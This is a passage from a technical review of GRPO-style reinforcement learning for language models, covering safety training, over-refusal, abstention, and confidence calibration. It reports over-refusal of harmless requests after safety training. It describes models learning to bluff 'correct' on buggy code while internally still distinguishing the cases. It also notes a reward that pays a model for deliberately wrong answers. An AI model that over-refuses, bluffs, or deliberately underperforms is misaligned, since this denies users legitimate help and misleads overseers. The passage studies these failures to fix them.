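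The ThinkSafe paper also compares its method with GRPO on a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a safety error of 48.2%. GRPO lowered the error to 37.0% in 21.3 hours, and ThinkSafe lowered it to 29.65% in about three hours, including data generation. In a third method, the model wrote its own answers, as under GRPO, but learned at every token to match the probabilities of a frozen copy of itself that had seen the refusal instruction. This lowered the error to 28.9% but took 37.2 hours. So a model can learn safety well from its own mostly unsafe answers if the training signal indicates at each token what a safer continuation would be.

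Imitation without the instruction fared much worse. Lee and colleagues sampled five ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. Qwen3-8B's safety error was 21.3% after training on these answers, compared with 19.6% before. The rule keeps a prompt with probability p⁵, which is 59% when the model answers it safely nine times in ten and one in 100,000 when it does so once in ten. The rule is extreme, since requiring only one safe answer would keep 41% of the prompts in the second case. But it shows that a method with no group mean or advantages can exclude the prompts a model usually answers unsafely even more thoroughly than GRPO does.

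### When no sampled answer is unsafe

Within-group rewards also give no training signal when every answer in a group is safe and gets the same reward. This may explain a failure reported by Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They tried to restore safety in VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. During training, a standing instruction told the model to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. They removed the instruction for the final test because people who download an open model may not use one.

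The model learned nothing from GRPO with eight answers per prompt on a set of 30 prompts, so Latif and colleagues enlarged the set to 1,000. The average training reward was then 0.855 out of 1, but the share of unsafe answers on 200 held-out harmful prompts fell only from 15.4% to 15.2% (95% interval for the change, −1.9 to +1.6 points). Exploratory runs with 30, 100 and 500 prompts ended with 21.3%, 19.5% and 17.4% unsafe answers, all worse than no training, though their other settings may have differed.

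Latif and colleagues think the instruction made the model refuse harmful requests all eight times, earning full reward for each refusal. In 300 steps of eight prompts, each of the 30 prompts comes up about 80 times. Most would soon stop contributing, and a few would dominate the updates. This is plausible, but they did not count the groups in which every answer received the same reward. Even in the larger set, when they sampled one answer to each of the 800 harmful prompts without the instruction, the model already answered 583 safely.

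Another possible reason for the poor test result is that GRPO taught the model to follow the instruction better, which does not help once the instruction is gone.

A different optimiser succeeded under the same instruction. It makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the parameters, has each copy answer ten prompts once, and moves the model towards the copies that scored best. It also pulls the parameters steadily back towards their starting values. With only 30 prompts, this reduced unsafe answers from 15.4% to 9.9%. This optimiser also uses relative scores, standardised over the 30 copies, but it compares whole models. One copy may refuse more requests than another, even if each copy would treat any given request the same way in all eight attempts.

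The contrast is suggestive at best, because the successful method used 90,000 answers in training and GRPO used 19,200, each result comes from one run, and earlier experiments had already used the test prompts. Without the pull towards the starting values, the same optimiser reached only 13.8%, and the interval for that change includes zero.

### How low the failure rate can go

A group whose answers are all safe provides no training signal, and most groups can reach that point before failures are as rare as a developer wants. If a model answers a harmful prompt unsafely 0.1% of the time, only about one in 125 groups of eight answers will contain an unsafe one. Yet at that rate, a service that received a million such requests a day would still give about a thousand harmful answers daily.

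The one-parameter model used earlier shows how e falls. The chance of a safe answer is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), writing the exponential in the usual way, and the failure rate is 1 − p. To keep the two uses of the letter apart, call the failure rate f for the calculation. The true gradient of the success rate is f(1 − f), and mean-centred training follows it apart from the factor (G − 1)/G. Let c be the step size times that factor. Each update then changes θ by c·f(1 − f) on average, and a small change in θ changes f by −f(1 − f) times as much. Together these give

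change in f per update = −c · f²(1 − f)²

For small f this is close to −c·f², so 1/f rises by about c at every update, whatever its current value. After t updates from a starting rate f₀,

f ≈ 1 / (1/f₀ + c·t)

The failure rate therefore falls roughly as 1/t. Each halving takes twice as long as the one before, whereas under exponential decay every halving would take the same time. This is because each failure in the sample moves θ by about the same amount, so each halving needs about the same number of failures. Each time the failure rate halves, the model has to write twice as many answers to produce that many failures.

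Supervised training on safe answers raises log p instead of p. In this model its gradient is f, without the factor (1 − f), and the failure rate changes by −c·f²(1 − f) per update. For small f, this is the same law as for raising p. The table gives the training time for each stage (the number of updates times the step size), computed with exact average gradients.

| Fall in the failure rate | Raising the success rate from own samples | Supervised training on safe answers |
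|---|---|---|
| 99.9% to 99% | 905 | 2.3 |
| 99% to 90% | 95 | 2.5 |
| 90% to 50% | 13 | 3.1 |
| 50% to 10% | 13 | 10 |
| 10% to 1% | 95 | 92 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 905 | 902 |

Supervised training has a large advantage over learning from the model's own samples when nearly every answer is unsafe, because its gradient is close to 1 while the other is close to 0. When nearly every answer is safe, the two gradients are practically equal. If p is the probability that the model samples a safe answer, the supervised gradient is 1/p times as large, because supervised training provides a safe answer every time, while a model learning from its own samples needs 1/p attempts on average to find one.

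Very little of this is specific to group comparison. Training with a critic or a fixed baseline follows the same average gradient, so the middle column would look the same for PPO. In groups of eight, mean-centring only multiplies the times in that column by 8/7, though it makes progress at both ends more erratic.

Standardisation speeds up learning on prompts the model already answers safely almost every time. In groups of eight, GRPO gives such a prompt a weight of √7, or about 2.65, compared with 0.875 for the mean-centred form. The failure rate therefore falls about three times as fast, but still as 1/t. If groups were much larger than 1/f, where f is the failure rate, it would fall as 1/t², but at a failure rate of 0.001 that would require many thousands of answers per prompt.

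The 1/t law also holds for models with more than one parameter. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved it for any finite list of answers with a logit for each, trained with the exact gradient. They also proved that this method cannot converge faster than 1/t. Their upper limit on the remaining loss is 1/(k²t), where k is the lowest probability that the best answer has at any point in training. If that answer starts at 1% and never falls below it, the limit is 10,000/t, so a low starting probability can slow all the training that follows.

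Mei and colleagues also showed that an entropy bonus makes convergence exponential, but towards a target that keeps some probability on every answer. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a bonus of strength 0.1, the target for one safe and one unsafe answer has a failure rate of 0.005%. With a thousand unsafe answers for each safe one, the failure rate is 4.3%, which may be too high.

In real training, the success rate can also "stagnate strictly below 100%" when the learning rate is fixed, according to the abstract of *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (2025), a paper that covers both REINFORCE and GRPO. The paper also derives a step-size threshold above which performance collapses, so a trainer cannot keep taking larger steps to shorten the tail of training.

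The KL penalty also limits how far training can reduce the failure rate. In a group of eight, a lone unsafe answer has a standardised advantage of −2.65, the most negative possible. Vojnovic and Yun's formula then implies that training can reduce the failure rate on a prompt by at most a factor of 1 + 2.65/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.04 the factor is 67, so if the reference model fails 10% of the time, the trained model will fail at least 0.15% of the time, however long training lasts. At β = 0.001 the factor is about 2,600. The limit comes from the usual form of GRPO's penalty combined with the bounded size of its advantages. Dropping the penalty removes this limit but not the slow tail.

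In a real model, progress on one prompt carries over to others, so the failure rate on a given prompt may fall faster than it would from training on that prompt's groups alone. None of the safety experiments here could detect failure rates near 0.1%. Beacon's best result, no harmful answers on StrongREJECT, comes from one answer to each of about 300 prompts, so the true rate could be as high as about 1%.

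### The opposite error: refusing harmless requests

A model can meet a minimum requirement of not being harmful by refusing every request. Refusing earns the full safety reward on harmful prompts, and because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts, it can also learn to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Researchers call this over-refusal.

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests even without a group comparison. Lee and colleagues tested a supervised method that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests immediately, with a fixed line in place of reasoning. The smallest Qwen3 model refused 5.2% of harmless requests before this training and 83.6% after it. The larger Qwen3 models ended between 32% and 62%. ThinkSafe, which is also supervised but keeps the reasoning and includes harmless examples, stayed between 1.2% and 6.4%. With plain GRPO,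 the rate after training ranged from 0.8% on one of Chen and colleagues' models to 25.6% on another.

The choice of reward for harmless prompts seems to matter a good deal. Suppose a refusal of a harmless question scores 1 for safety, 0 for usefulness and 0.5 for honesty, and a helpful answer scores 0.9 on all three. A reward for safety alone gives the refusal the higher score, so GRPO makes it more likely. Beacon's reward for harmless prompts is the lower of the safety score and the average of all three scores, which gives the refusal 0.5 and the helpful answer 0.9.

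This correction works only if the group contains a helpful answer. A model that refuses a harmless request 99% of the time produces only refusals in 92% of its groups of eight, and over-refusal then persists for the same reason that unsafe answers do. Beacon's anchor on harmless prompts still acts in such groups, pulling the model towards the original, which hardly ever refused those prompts. When Chen and colleagues removed the anchor from the full method, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.2% to 6.6%. When they removed the separate rewards instead, refusals rose to 7.8%. A strong KL penalty is thus harmful on prompts where the reference model is unsafe and useful on those where it is helpful, which is a good reason to set the penalty separately for the two kinds of prompt.

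In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) suggest that over-refusal persists because models decide too early. They examined the reasoning of four open models on 1,000 harmful prompts. In most cases the models never explored a harmful reading of the request, and when they did, their final answers tended to become harmful too. A model that never works out what a harmful request would involve may have trouble telling it from a harmless one that sounds similar.

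They therefore rewarded the model for harmful content in its private reasoning, up to a cap, and for a safe final answer. They also mixed in harmless prompts with a reward for helpfulness, to keep the model from refusing everything. They first tried GRPO with groups of eight, adding the reasoning and safety rewards together on harmful prompts. The safety of the answers soon levelled off, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where the answers also became less helpful.

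Kim and Kumar attribute this to a mismatch between the two goals, one of which is much easier to reach. Standardisation probably made it worse, because once all eight answers are equally safe, it turns even small differences in how harmful the reasoning is into full-sized advantages.

The version that worked gives the reasoning and the answer separate rewards, each applied only to its own tokens. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance between safety and over-refusal among the tested open models of its size. It did about as well as an earlier safety-trained model with seven billion parameters.

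## Honesty: admitting ignorance, bluffing and stated confidence

A right-or-wrong reward gives an admission of ignorance the same score as a false answer. If a group of eight contains only these two kinds of answer, every reward is equal and the group provides no training signal. If one of the eight is correct, the admissions and the false answers all get the same negative advantage. A guess can therefore sometimes earn a positive advantage, but an admission of ignorance cannot.

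Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, found that a model trained this way almost stopped abstaining. To fix this, they gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a false answer. In a group made up of "I don't know" and false answers, the "I don't know" answers now score above the mean, so training makes them more likely.

Two models were trained with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. These are the results on CRAG's test questions for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which could read retrieved documents before answering.

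| Training | Correct | False | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Imitating reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, three-level reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-level reward halved the rate of false answers and lowered the rate of correct ones by 3.7 points. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-level reward said it didn't know 84.5% of the time and gave a false answer the other 15.5%. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly all of them falsely.

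Wei and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the model abstains only when it lacks the knowledge. Without retrieved documents, the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, cut its false answers from 61.4% to 12.9% on average over four tests, but its correct answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%. On the hardest test, correct answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%, so the model had stopped giving about half the answers it used to get right.

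### When abstaining pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an admission of ignorance 0 and a false answer −L. Let p be the probability that the model is right if it attempts an answer. An attempt then earns on average

p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L

This is below zero, and abstaining is the better choice, when

p < L/(1 + L)

The threshold is 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. This threshold is known as Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on when a classifier should decline to decide.

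Subtracting the group mean applies this rule. An admission earns 0, so its mean-centred advantage is the negative of the group mean. With L = 1, suppose a group has two admissions, two correct answers and four false ones. The mean is −0.25, so each admission gets +0.25. If four answers are correct and two are false, the mean is +0.25 and each admission gets −0.25. Whether training encourages or discourages the same admission therefore depends on how much the model knows about the question.

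Relative comparison can teach a model something about its own limits without labels for which questions it knows, which supervised methods need. To make such labels, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and marked the question as unknown if none was correct. On CRAG, adding these labels to the three-level reward lowered the share of correct answers minus the share of false ones from 37.2 to 32.7 points. They suspect that the labels went out of date as the model learned. This can't happen to a group mean, because the program samples new answers for each group.

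The expected reward determines how confident a model must be for answering to earn more than admitting ignorance, so training with a critic would aim at the same threshold. A developer can move this threshold by changing the reward for an admission. If correct answers earn 1 and false answers earn −1, rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for admissions set it at 25%, 50% and 75%. When Wei and colleagues tried these three values, the model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions, so abstentions rose with the threshold, as expected.

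Relative rewards can teach a model to abstain only if it sometimes abstains already, because training cannot reinforce an answer that the model never samples. The Llama model said "I don't know" to 7.7% of questions before training, so there were abstentions to reinforce.

### How the rest of the group changes the penalty

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, wanted to push the model harder towards abstaining on hard questions and away from it on easy ones. They first replaced the reward of 0 for admitting ignorance with 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the share of the group's attempts that were correct. Admitting ignorance then earns almost 1 on a question the model nearly always gets wrong.

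This change also altered the advantages of the other answers. For example, in a group with one correct answer, four false ones and three admissions, p̂ is 0.2 and an admission earns 0.6.

| Answer | Standardised advantage, admission earns 0 | Standardised advantage, admission earns 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.98 | +1.34 |
| "I don't know" | +0.54 | +0.87 |
| False | −0.90 | −0.99 |

The correct answer still earns a reward of 1, but its advantage shrinks by a third because the higher reward for admitting ignorance raises both the group's mean and its standard deviation. In the experiment, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points, while the F1 score for abstentions, which combines precision and recall, rose by only 0.15.

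Pan and colleagues therefore leave the rewards unchanged, compute the advantages as usual and then add 1 − 2p̂ only to the advantages of the admissions, so the correct answer keeps its advantage of +1.98. With this change, accuracy was practically the same as with plain three-level rewards (72.6% against 72.7%), and abstention was better on 17 of 31 datasets, barely more than half. Each version was trained only once.

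The adjustment only doubles the difference in average reward between attempting and abstaining. It doesn't change when abstaining is better. The average reward for an attempt is 2p − 1, so abstaining for a reward of 1 − 2p is better exactly when p is below one half, as before.

Standardisation can move the threshold, however. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analysed a model that rarely attempts an answer. If one answer in a group of eight is an attempt and the rest are admissions of ignorance, the attempt gets a standardised advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty L for a wrong answer. The average advantage is therefore positive whenever the model is right more than half the time. With L = 9, a model that is right 60% of the time should abstain, but GRPO reinforces its lone attempts.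 Mean-centring alone preserves the size of the penalty and gives such attempts an average advantage of about −2.6.

This is another effect of the scale invariance of standardised advantages, which also undermined an attempt to let users choose the threshold. The user states a target accuracy t in the prompt, and a false answer receives a penalty of t/(1 − t), which sets the threshold at exactly t. Researchers trained a model on many such targets with GRPO and found that the targets had no effect on its behaviour.

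He, He and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards. When there are two, the standardised advantages depend only on how many answers received each reward. In a group of two false answers and six admissions of ignorance, each false answer gets an advantage of −1.73 whether the penalty for it was 0.1 or 9.

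He and colleagues dropped the division by the standard deviation, and a four-billion-parameter model learned to follow the accuracy target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. It still missed the 90% target on average over eight tests, mainly because of difficult factual questions. When they put the division back, the model again abstained equally often at every target.

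Dropping the division was not enough. The penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1, so with mean-centring alone, a few groups with high targets can dominate the update. Multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by 1 − t keeps them between −1 and 1 and doesn't change the threshold. But when He and colleagues scaled the rewards this way from the start, the model failed to distinguish between the targets. Training worked when they started with the full penalties and gradually moved to the reduced ones.

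### When abstaining takes over

The threshold describes the best choice for each question separately, but training on one question can also change the model's answers to others. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school word problems, using mean-centred advantages and groups of eight. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of its attempts, so abstaining and answering have the same expected reward at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

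At a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of held-out problems. At four times the penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training, even though answering those would have earned a high reward. The model seems to have learned a single policy for nearly the whole training set, based on its average success rate.

Che and colleagues describe how this can happen. Let a be the probability that the model attempts a question. The average push on the log-odds of attempting is

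a(1 − a) × ((1 + L)p − L)

If attempts lose on average over the training set, and the questions share parameters, then the losses on hard questions make the model less likely to answer easy ones too. As the probability of attempting an answer, a, approaches zero, the gradient that could restore the answers also approaches zero. A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't help much, because its gradient with respect to the log-odds also contains the factor a(1 − a).

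They tested this on trivia questions, mixing easy questions with hard ones so that answering everything would lose. Within ten training steps, the median probability of attempting an easy question fell from nearly 1 to below 0.01. When forced to answer, the model was still right on 94% to 97% of the easy questions. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions in a control run, the model kept answering the easy ones. In a single run, a seven-billion-parameter model also collapsed, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

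These runs used the leave-one-out baseline, so standardisation did not cause the collapse. Discarding silent groups wouldn't prevent it, since the filter leaves the direction of the average reward update unchanged. The risk of collapse depends on the mixture of questions and on the penalty. With retrieved documents, the untrained Llama model in *TruthRL* was right slightly more often than wrong, so at L = 1 the average reward for attempting an answer was positive. That may be why the model did not collapse.

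### Bluffing about what nobody checks

In those word problems, "I don't know" is the safe choice because it always earns the same reward, but in other tasks the safe choice is a lie. Bottman and Oblomkov's clearest example is a model that has to say whether a Python program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm by running the program. It can also answer "correct", which no finite set of tests can confirm.

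Their reward pays b for "correct", unchecked, and r for "buggy" with an input that the checker accepts. A failed attempt earns 0. On a buggy program, "correct" is therefore a bluff that always earns b. Let p now be the rate at which the checker accepts the model's attempts. An attempt earns pr on average, so in any group that contains both kinds of answer, the average push favours the attempt if

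pr/b > 1

and the bluff if pr/b is below 1. The abstention threshold is the same rule. Adding L to all three rewards changes no advantage, and an admission then earns b = L while a correct answer earns r = 1 + L.

They compared this prediction with training runs in seven settings. In four, the model had to say whether a statement follows from given facts and rules written in Datalog, a simple logic language. Two used code, and one used the word problems. They called a run collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the items where bluffing was possible. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed.

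Honesty did not necessarily rise smoothly above 1. The table gives the results for one of the code models, which has three billion parameters. Before this training, it correctly identified 66% of buggy programs and 80% of correct ones.

| pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy, step 10 | Same, step 100 | Correct programs called correct, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 26% | 39% | 97% |
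| 2 | 51% | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 87% | 93% | 45% |

At a ratio of 1.25, the model had stopped calling any program buggy by step 30 and was still recovering at step 100. This happened because training makes the model more likely to answer "correct" on correct programs. The model uses the same parameters for buggy programs, so it also becomes more likely to answer "correct" on those.

Bottman and Oblomkov put this pull into the condition. To a first approximation, an update makes the model more honest on buggy programs if

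p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate averaged over buggy programs, with more weight on those where the model still gives both verdicts. For the code task, κ = s × W₀/W₁. W₀ is the sum of h(1 − h) over the correct programs, where h is the probability of answering "buggy", and W₁ is the same sum over the buggy ones. The factor s measures how far an update on correct programs moves the verdict on buggy ones, compared with an update on other buggy programs. For this model s was 0.89 and W₀/W₁ was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92. Honesty should rise from the start only if pr/b is above about 2.1, where p is the ordinary success rate.

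As the model becomes sure of the correct programs, h(1 − h) shrinks for them and κ falls, which explains why honesty first drops and then recovers. Removing the correct programs from training eliminated the drop, and the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy at step 10. But by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy.

The opposite can also happen. If the reward for finding bugs is too high, training on buggy programs makes the model call every program buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov estimated from measurements made before training that this happens above a reward ratio of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, both code models judged correct programs about as well as they had before training. At 3, they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. Each figure comes from one run, but both models show the same change.

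### Why the checker matters beyond the average pay

The model also stayed honest in some runs slightly below the threshold. To find out why, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery, which gives a reward of r at random, whether or not the attempt is valid. The probability of a reward equals the model's success rate before training, so the average reward is initially the same under both.

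In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine runs with the lottery collapsed, while five of those with the checker stayed honest or became honest again, two ended in between and two collapsed. At a ratio of 0.95, for instance, all four runs with the checker fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then climbed to between 68% and 85%.

The checker rewards only valid attempts, so the model gets better at making them. In those four runs, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the current ratio from 0.95 to about 1.07. Honesty depends on the attempts improving before bluffs replace them, because a group that contains only bluffs gives no signal.

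This suggests starting with a generous reward and reducing it once the model has improved. On the harder Datalog task, the researchers first rewarded only answers with a valid proof or refutation, which raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to a reward with a ratio of 0.92 for the original model. In three runs, honesty stayed at or above 67% throughout and ended between 78% and 82%. When they trained the original model with that final reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20% and 47%.

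The comparison isn't quite even, because the first schedule includes 200 extra training steps and all three runs start from the same improved model. The result still fits the rule, since the ratio for the improved model was 1.07. Better attempts are only part of the benefit, as an easier task showed. A generous phase with the lottery left the success rate on that task unchanged, and after the cut the model fell to 29% honest but still ended at 83%. By then the model had become sure of the other class of prompts, so those prompts pulled on it only weakly.

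The collapsed models could still tell statements that follow from those that don't. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. On the easier Datalog task, the probe still ranked a statement that follows above one that doesn't 92% to 99% of the time after the collapse, even though the model now labeled nearly every statement as following. This is good evidence that the models were bluffing, at least in the sense that their answers left out a distinction they still represented.

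All these runs used mean-centred advantages. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that standardised advantages would move the threshold on the easier Datalog task from pr/b = 1 to r = b, where pr/b = 0.77. If every attempt in a group succeeds, the only rewards are r and b, and dividing by the small difference between them makes the advantages large. Standardisation would therefore help honesty here, but they did not test this.

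### Stating a probability

A model can also be honest by stating the probability that its answer is right. A reward for correctness alone doesn't teach this because, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out, the reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it never penalises a confident error more than a hesitant one. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) found that models trained with GRPO gave at least 99% confidence to 60.6% to 68.5% of their wrong answers. With an objective based on the Brier score, the share was 0.3% to 1.2%.

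The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. Using the negative Brier score as the reward should therefore teach honest forecasts.

Dividing by the standard deviation can undo this. Suppose an event has a 72% chance of happening, and the two forecasts in a group are 70% and 80%. The 70% forecast is closer to the truth and scores better on average.

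| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 70% | Reward for 80% | Mean-centred advantage of 80% | Standardised advantage of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens | 72% | −0.09 | −0.04 | +0.025 | +1 |
| Doesn't happen | 28% | −0.49 | −0.64 | −0.075 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.202 | −0.208 | −0.003 | +0.44 |

The higher forecast wins more often but loses by more when it is wrong. Mean-centring keeps the sizes of these gains and losses, so it correctly favours 70%. Standardisation in a group of two keeps only which forecast won, so the higher one gains on average whenever the event is more likely than not. The same is true of 90% against 80%, or 99% against 90%, and training therefore pushes the forecast to 100%.

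Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this in experiments with another proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. In an artificial task with 20 kinds of event, GRPO training led to the highest available forecast for every kind with a true probability above one half and the lowest for every kind below it. They then used results from real experiments to train a four-billion-parameter model to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell, with groups of four sampled answers.

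| Method | Average gap between forecasts and frequencies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, standardised | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO, mean-centred | 0.036 | 68% |
| Leave-one-out baseline | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO with a critic | 0.038 | 67% |

Removing the division was enough to make GRPO as well calibrated as PPO. Accuracy hardly differed, so a developer who measured only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

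In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. In large groups, standardisation has the same effect as dividing each outcome's true probability by the standard deviation of the forecasts' scores when that outcome occurs. If the sampled forecasts disagree widely about an outcome, their scores vary a lot when it occurs, so it gets too little weight. The forecasts can therefore become too flat as well as too confident, or favour the wrong outcome. When the researchers trained a large model to forecast real events, standardisation worsened its probability scores but left its accuracy largely unchanged.

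*EmoCaliber* (2025) reports the same overconfidence in a model that judges the emotions in images. Most of the model's stated confidence was above 90%. The problem eased after its developers removed the division and switched to a logarithmic reward. Because they made both changes, the result is weaker evidence about the division.

All forecasts of one event share an outcome, but when a model states its confidence in its own answers to a mathematics problem, some of the eight answers may be right and others wrong. In a mixed group, standardisation divides the rewards for right and wrong answers by the same standard deviation, so it doesn't favour either. If all eight answers are correct, however, their rewards differ only because of the stated confidence, and standardisation enlarges these small differences into a strong push towards more confidence. This probably makes the model overconfident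 on problems it usually solves, though none of these experiments isolates the effect.

### What mean-centring leaves unsolved

Mean-centring removes this distortion, because the average update again points along the gradient of the proper score. Ye and colleagues prove this only for forecasts from fixed evidence, so their proof doesn't guarantee that an agent that also searches for its evidence will be well calibrated.

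The model must also vary its stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model learns only from the confidence values it samples during training. If it says "95%" every time, comparing its answers within a group cannot teach it to say "60%". He et al. saw a milder form of this in a model trained to state its confidence, which used only steps of 0.1 although its prompt allowed any number of decimals.

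A proper scoring rule can even reward a model for becoming less accurate. If the reward is 1 minus the Brier score, a model that is right 30% of the time and states 30% confidence gets an average reward of 0.79. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence, it gets 1. Che and colleagues show that a pure Brier reward has this effect on every question the model gets right less than half the time. They therefore add a separate reward for correctness and prove that greater accuracy always increases the average total reward if the correctness reward is greater than 1.

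They propose this combination instead of rewarding abstention. The model answers every question during training and reports its confidence, and the developer applies the threshold only when people use the model. On the mixture of trivia questions that had led the abstaining model to stop answering, the share of questions it would answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But their program read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would state the same confidence in words.

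## Ways of putting a fixed standard back

When every answer to a prompt fails, comparing rewards only within the group discards the fact that they all failed. Researchers have found many ways to keep this information. Some only make the failed answers less likely, while others also add information about what a better answer would look like. The difference matters most for prompts the model never gets right.

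### Invented rewards

The simplest remedy changes only how advantages are calculated. *NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds an imaginary answer with the highest possible reward to every group before computing the mean and standard deviation. This answer has no text, so the model cannot learn to imitate it. If all eight real answers are wrong, the nine rewards have a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.31, and every real answer gets an advantage of −0.35. If one of the eight is correct, the correct answer's advantage falls from +2.65 to +1.87, and each wrong answer's advantage falls from −0.38 to −0.53. Answers in all-correct groups still get zero advantage, because the imaginary reward equals the real ones.

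Penalising wrong answers more strongly than rewarding correct ones can destabilise training. In an earlier scheme with fixed advantages of +0.1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, Nan and colleagues saw a run collapse, and the number of fully solved problems fell sharply. They therefore kept standardisation and clipped downward changes more tightly than upward ones.

They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics. On the 2025 AIME competition, it answered 10.9% of attempts correctly, compared with 10.0% for GRPO, and solved 60.0% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 53.3% for GRPO. On the easier MATH test, its accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 76.2% for GRPO and 76.9% for PPO.

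Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO), from He and colleagues, who also proposed the Advantage Collapse Rate, adds invented rewards only when many groups are silent. The threshold starts at 50% silent groups, and the method adjusts it during training. The number of invented rewards grows with the collapse rate. At a rate of 60%, a silent group of eight gets seven invented rewards, which give every real answer an advantage of −0.77 if all are wrong and +0.77 if all are correct.

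The invented rewards for all-wrong groups are at most 0.1, but this limit doesn't affect the advantages because standardisation cancels the scale. A single invented reward of 0.1 produces the same advantage of −0.35 as NGRPO's reward of 1.

AVSPO raised accuracy on mathematics tests by four to six percentage points for models of every size tested. It also lowered the collapse rate by about 60%, to between 11% and 18%. The lower collapse rate is weaker evidence of learning than the gain in accuracy, because adding an invented reward to a group whose rewards are all equal gives it a positive standard deviation whether or not the model learns anything.

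We can calculate how much the invented rewards change the average update. The average score of a wrong answer is −∇p/(1 − p), so an advantage of −c in every all-wrong group of eight adds

c × (1 − p)⁷ × ∇p

At p = 0.01, GRPO's weight on ∇p is 2.61. One invented reward raises it by 0.33 (13%), and seven raise it by 0.72 (28%). As with a fixed baseline, the average update for the prompt keeps the same direction, and the addition is only noise if the model cannot reach a correct answer.

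So invented rewards restore the judgement that the answers are bad, but give no information about what should replace them. This may be why NGRPO ended slightly worse than plain GRPO when Chen and colleagues tried it on safety training. AVSPO's reported gains are on mathematics, where the all-wrong groups these methods address are common. *Don't Waste Mistakes* found that, with 16 answers per group, nearly 45% of groups were all wrong early in training and about 35% at the end.

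### Adding real mistakes to prompts the model has mastered

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, studied the opposite case. They kept only the roughly 4,300 mathematics problems that a model had solved in all eight attempts, and compared ways of getting more use out of them. One way was to add k imaginary rewards of zero to each all-correct group, which gives every real answer the same positive advantage. These are the results for a four-billion-parameter model, averaged over eight tests of mathematics, reasoning and instruction following.

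| Zero rewards added | Advantage of each correct answer | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 0 | 38.7 |
| 1 | +0.33 | 36.6 |
| 2 | +0.47 | 32.9 |
| 3 | +0.58 | 35.9 |
| 8 | +0.97 | 32.4 |

The untrained model scored 35.8, so three of the four versions improved it only marginally or not at all. A smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 30.7 with three added zeros, up from 28.9 with GRPO. Larger advantages therefore do not always help. When a model is right nearly every time, ∇p is small, and a positive push on every answer mostly reinforces whatever the model happened to write.

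Plain GRPO still raised the larger model's score by three points on these supposedly exhausted problems. A model can solve a problem eight times in a row and still fail it on a later attempt, so the larger model probably failed some of these problems during training.

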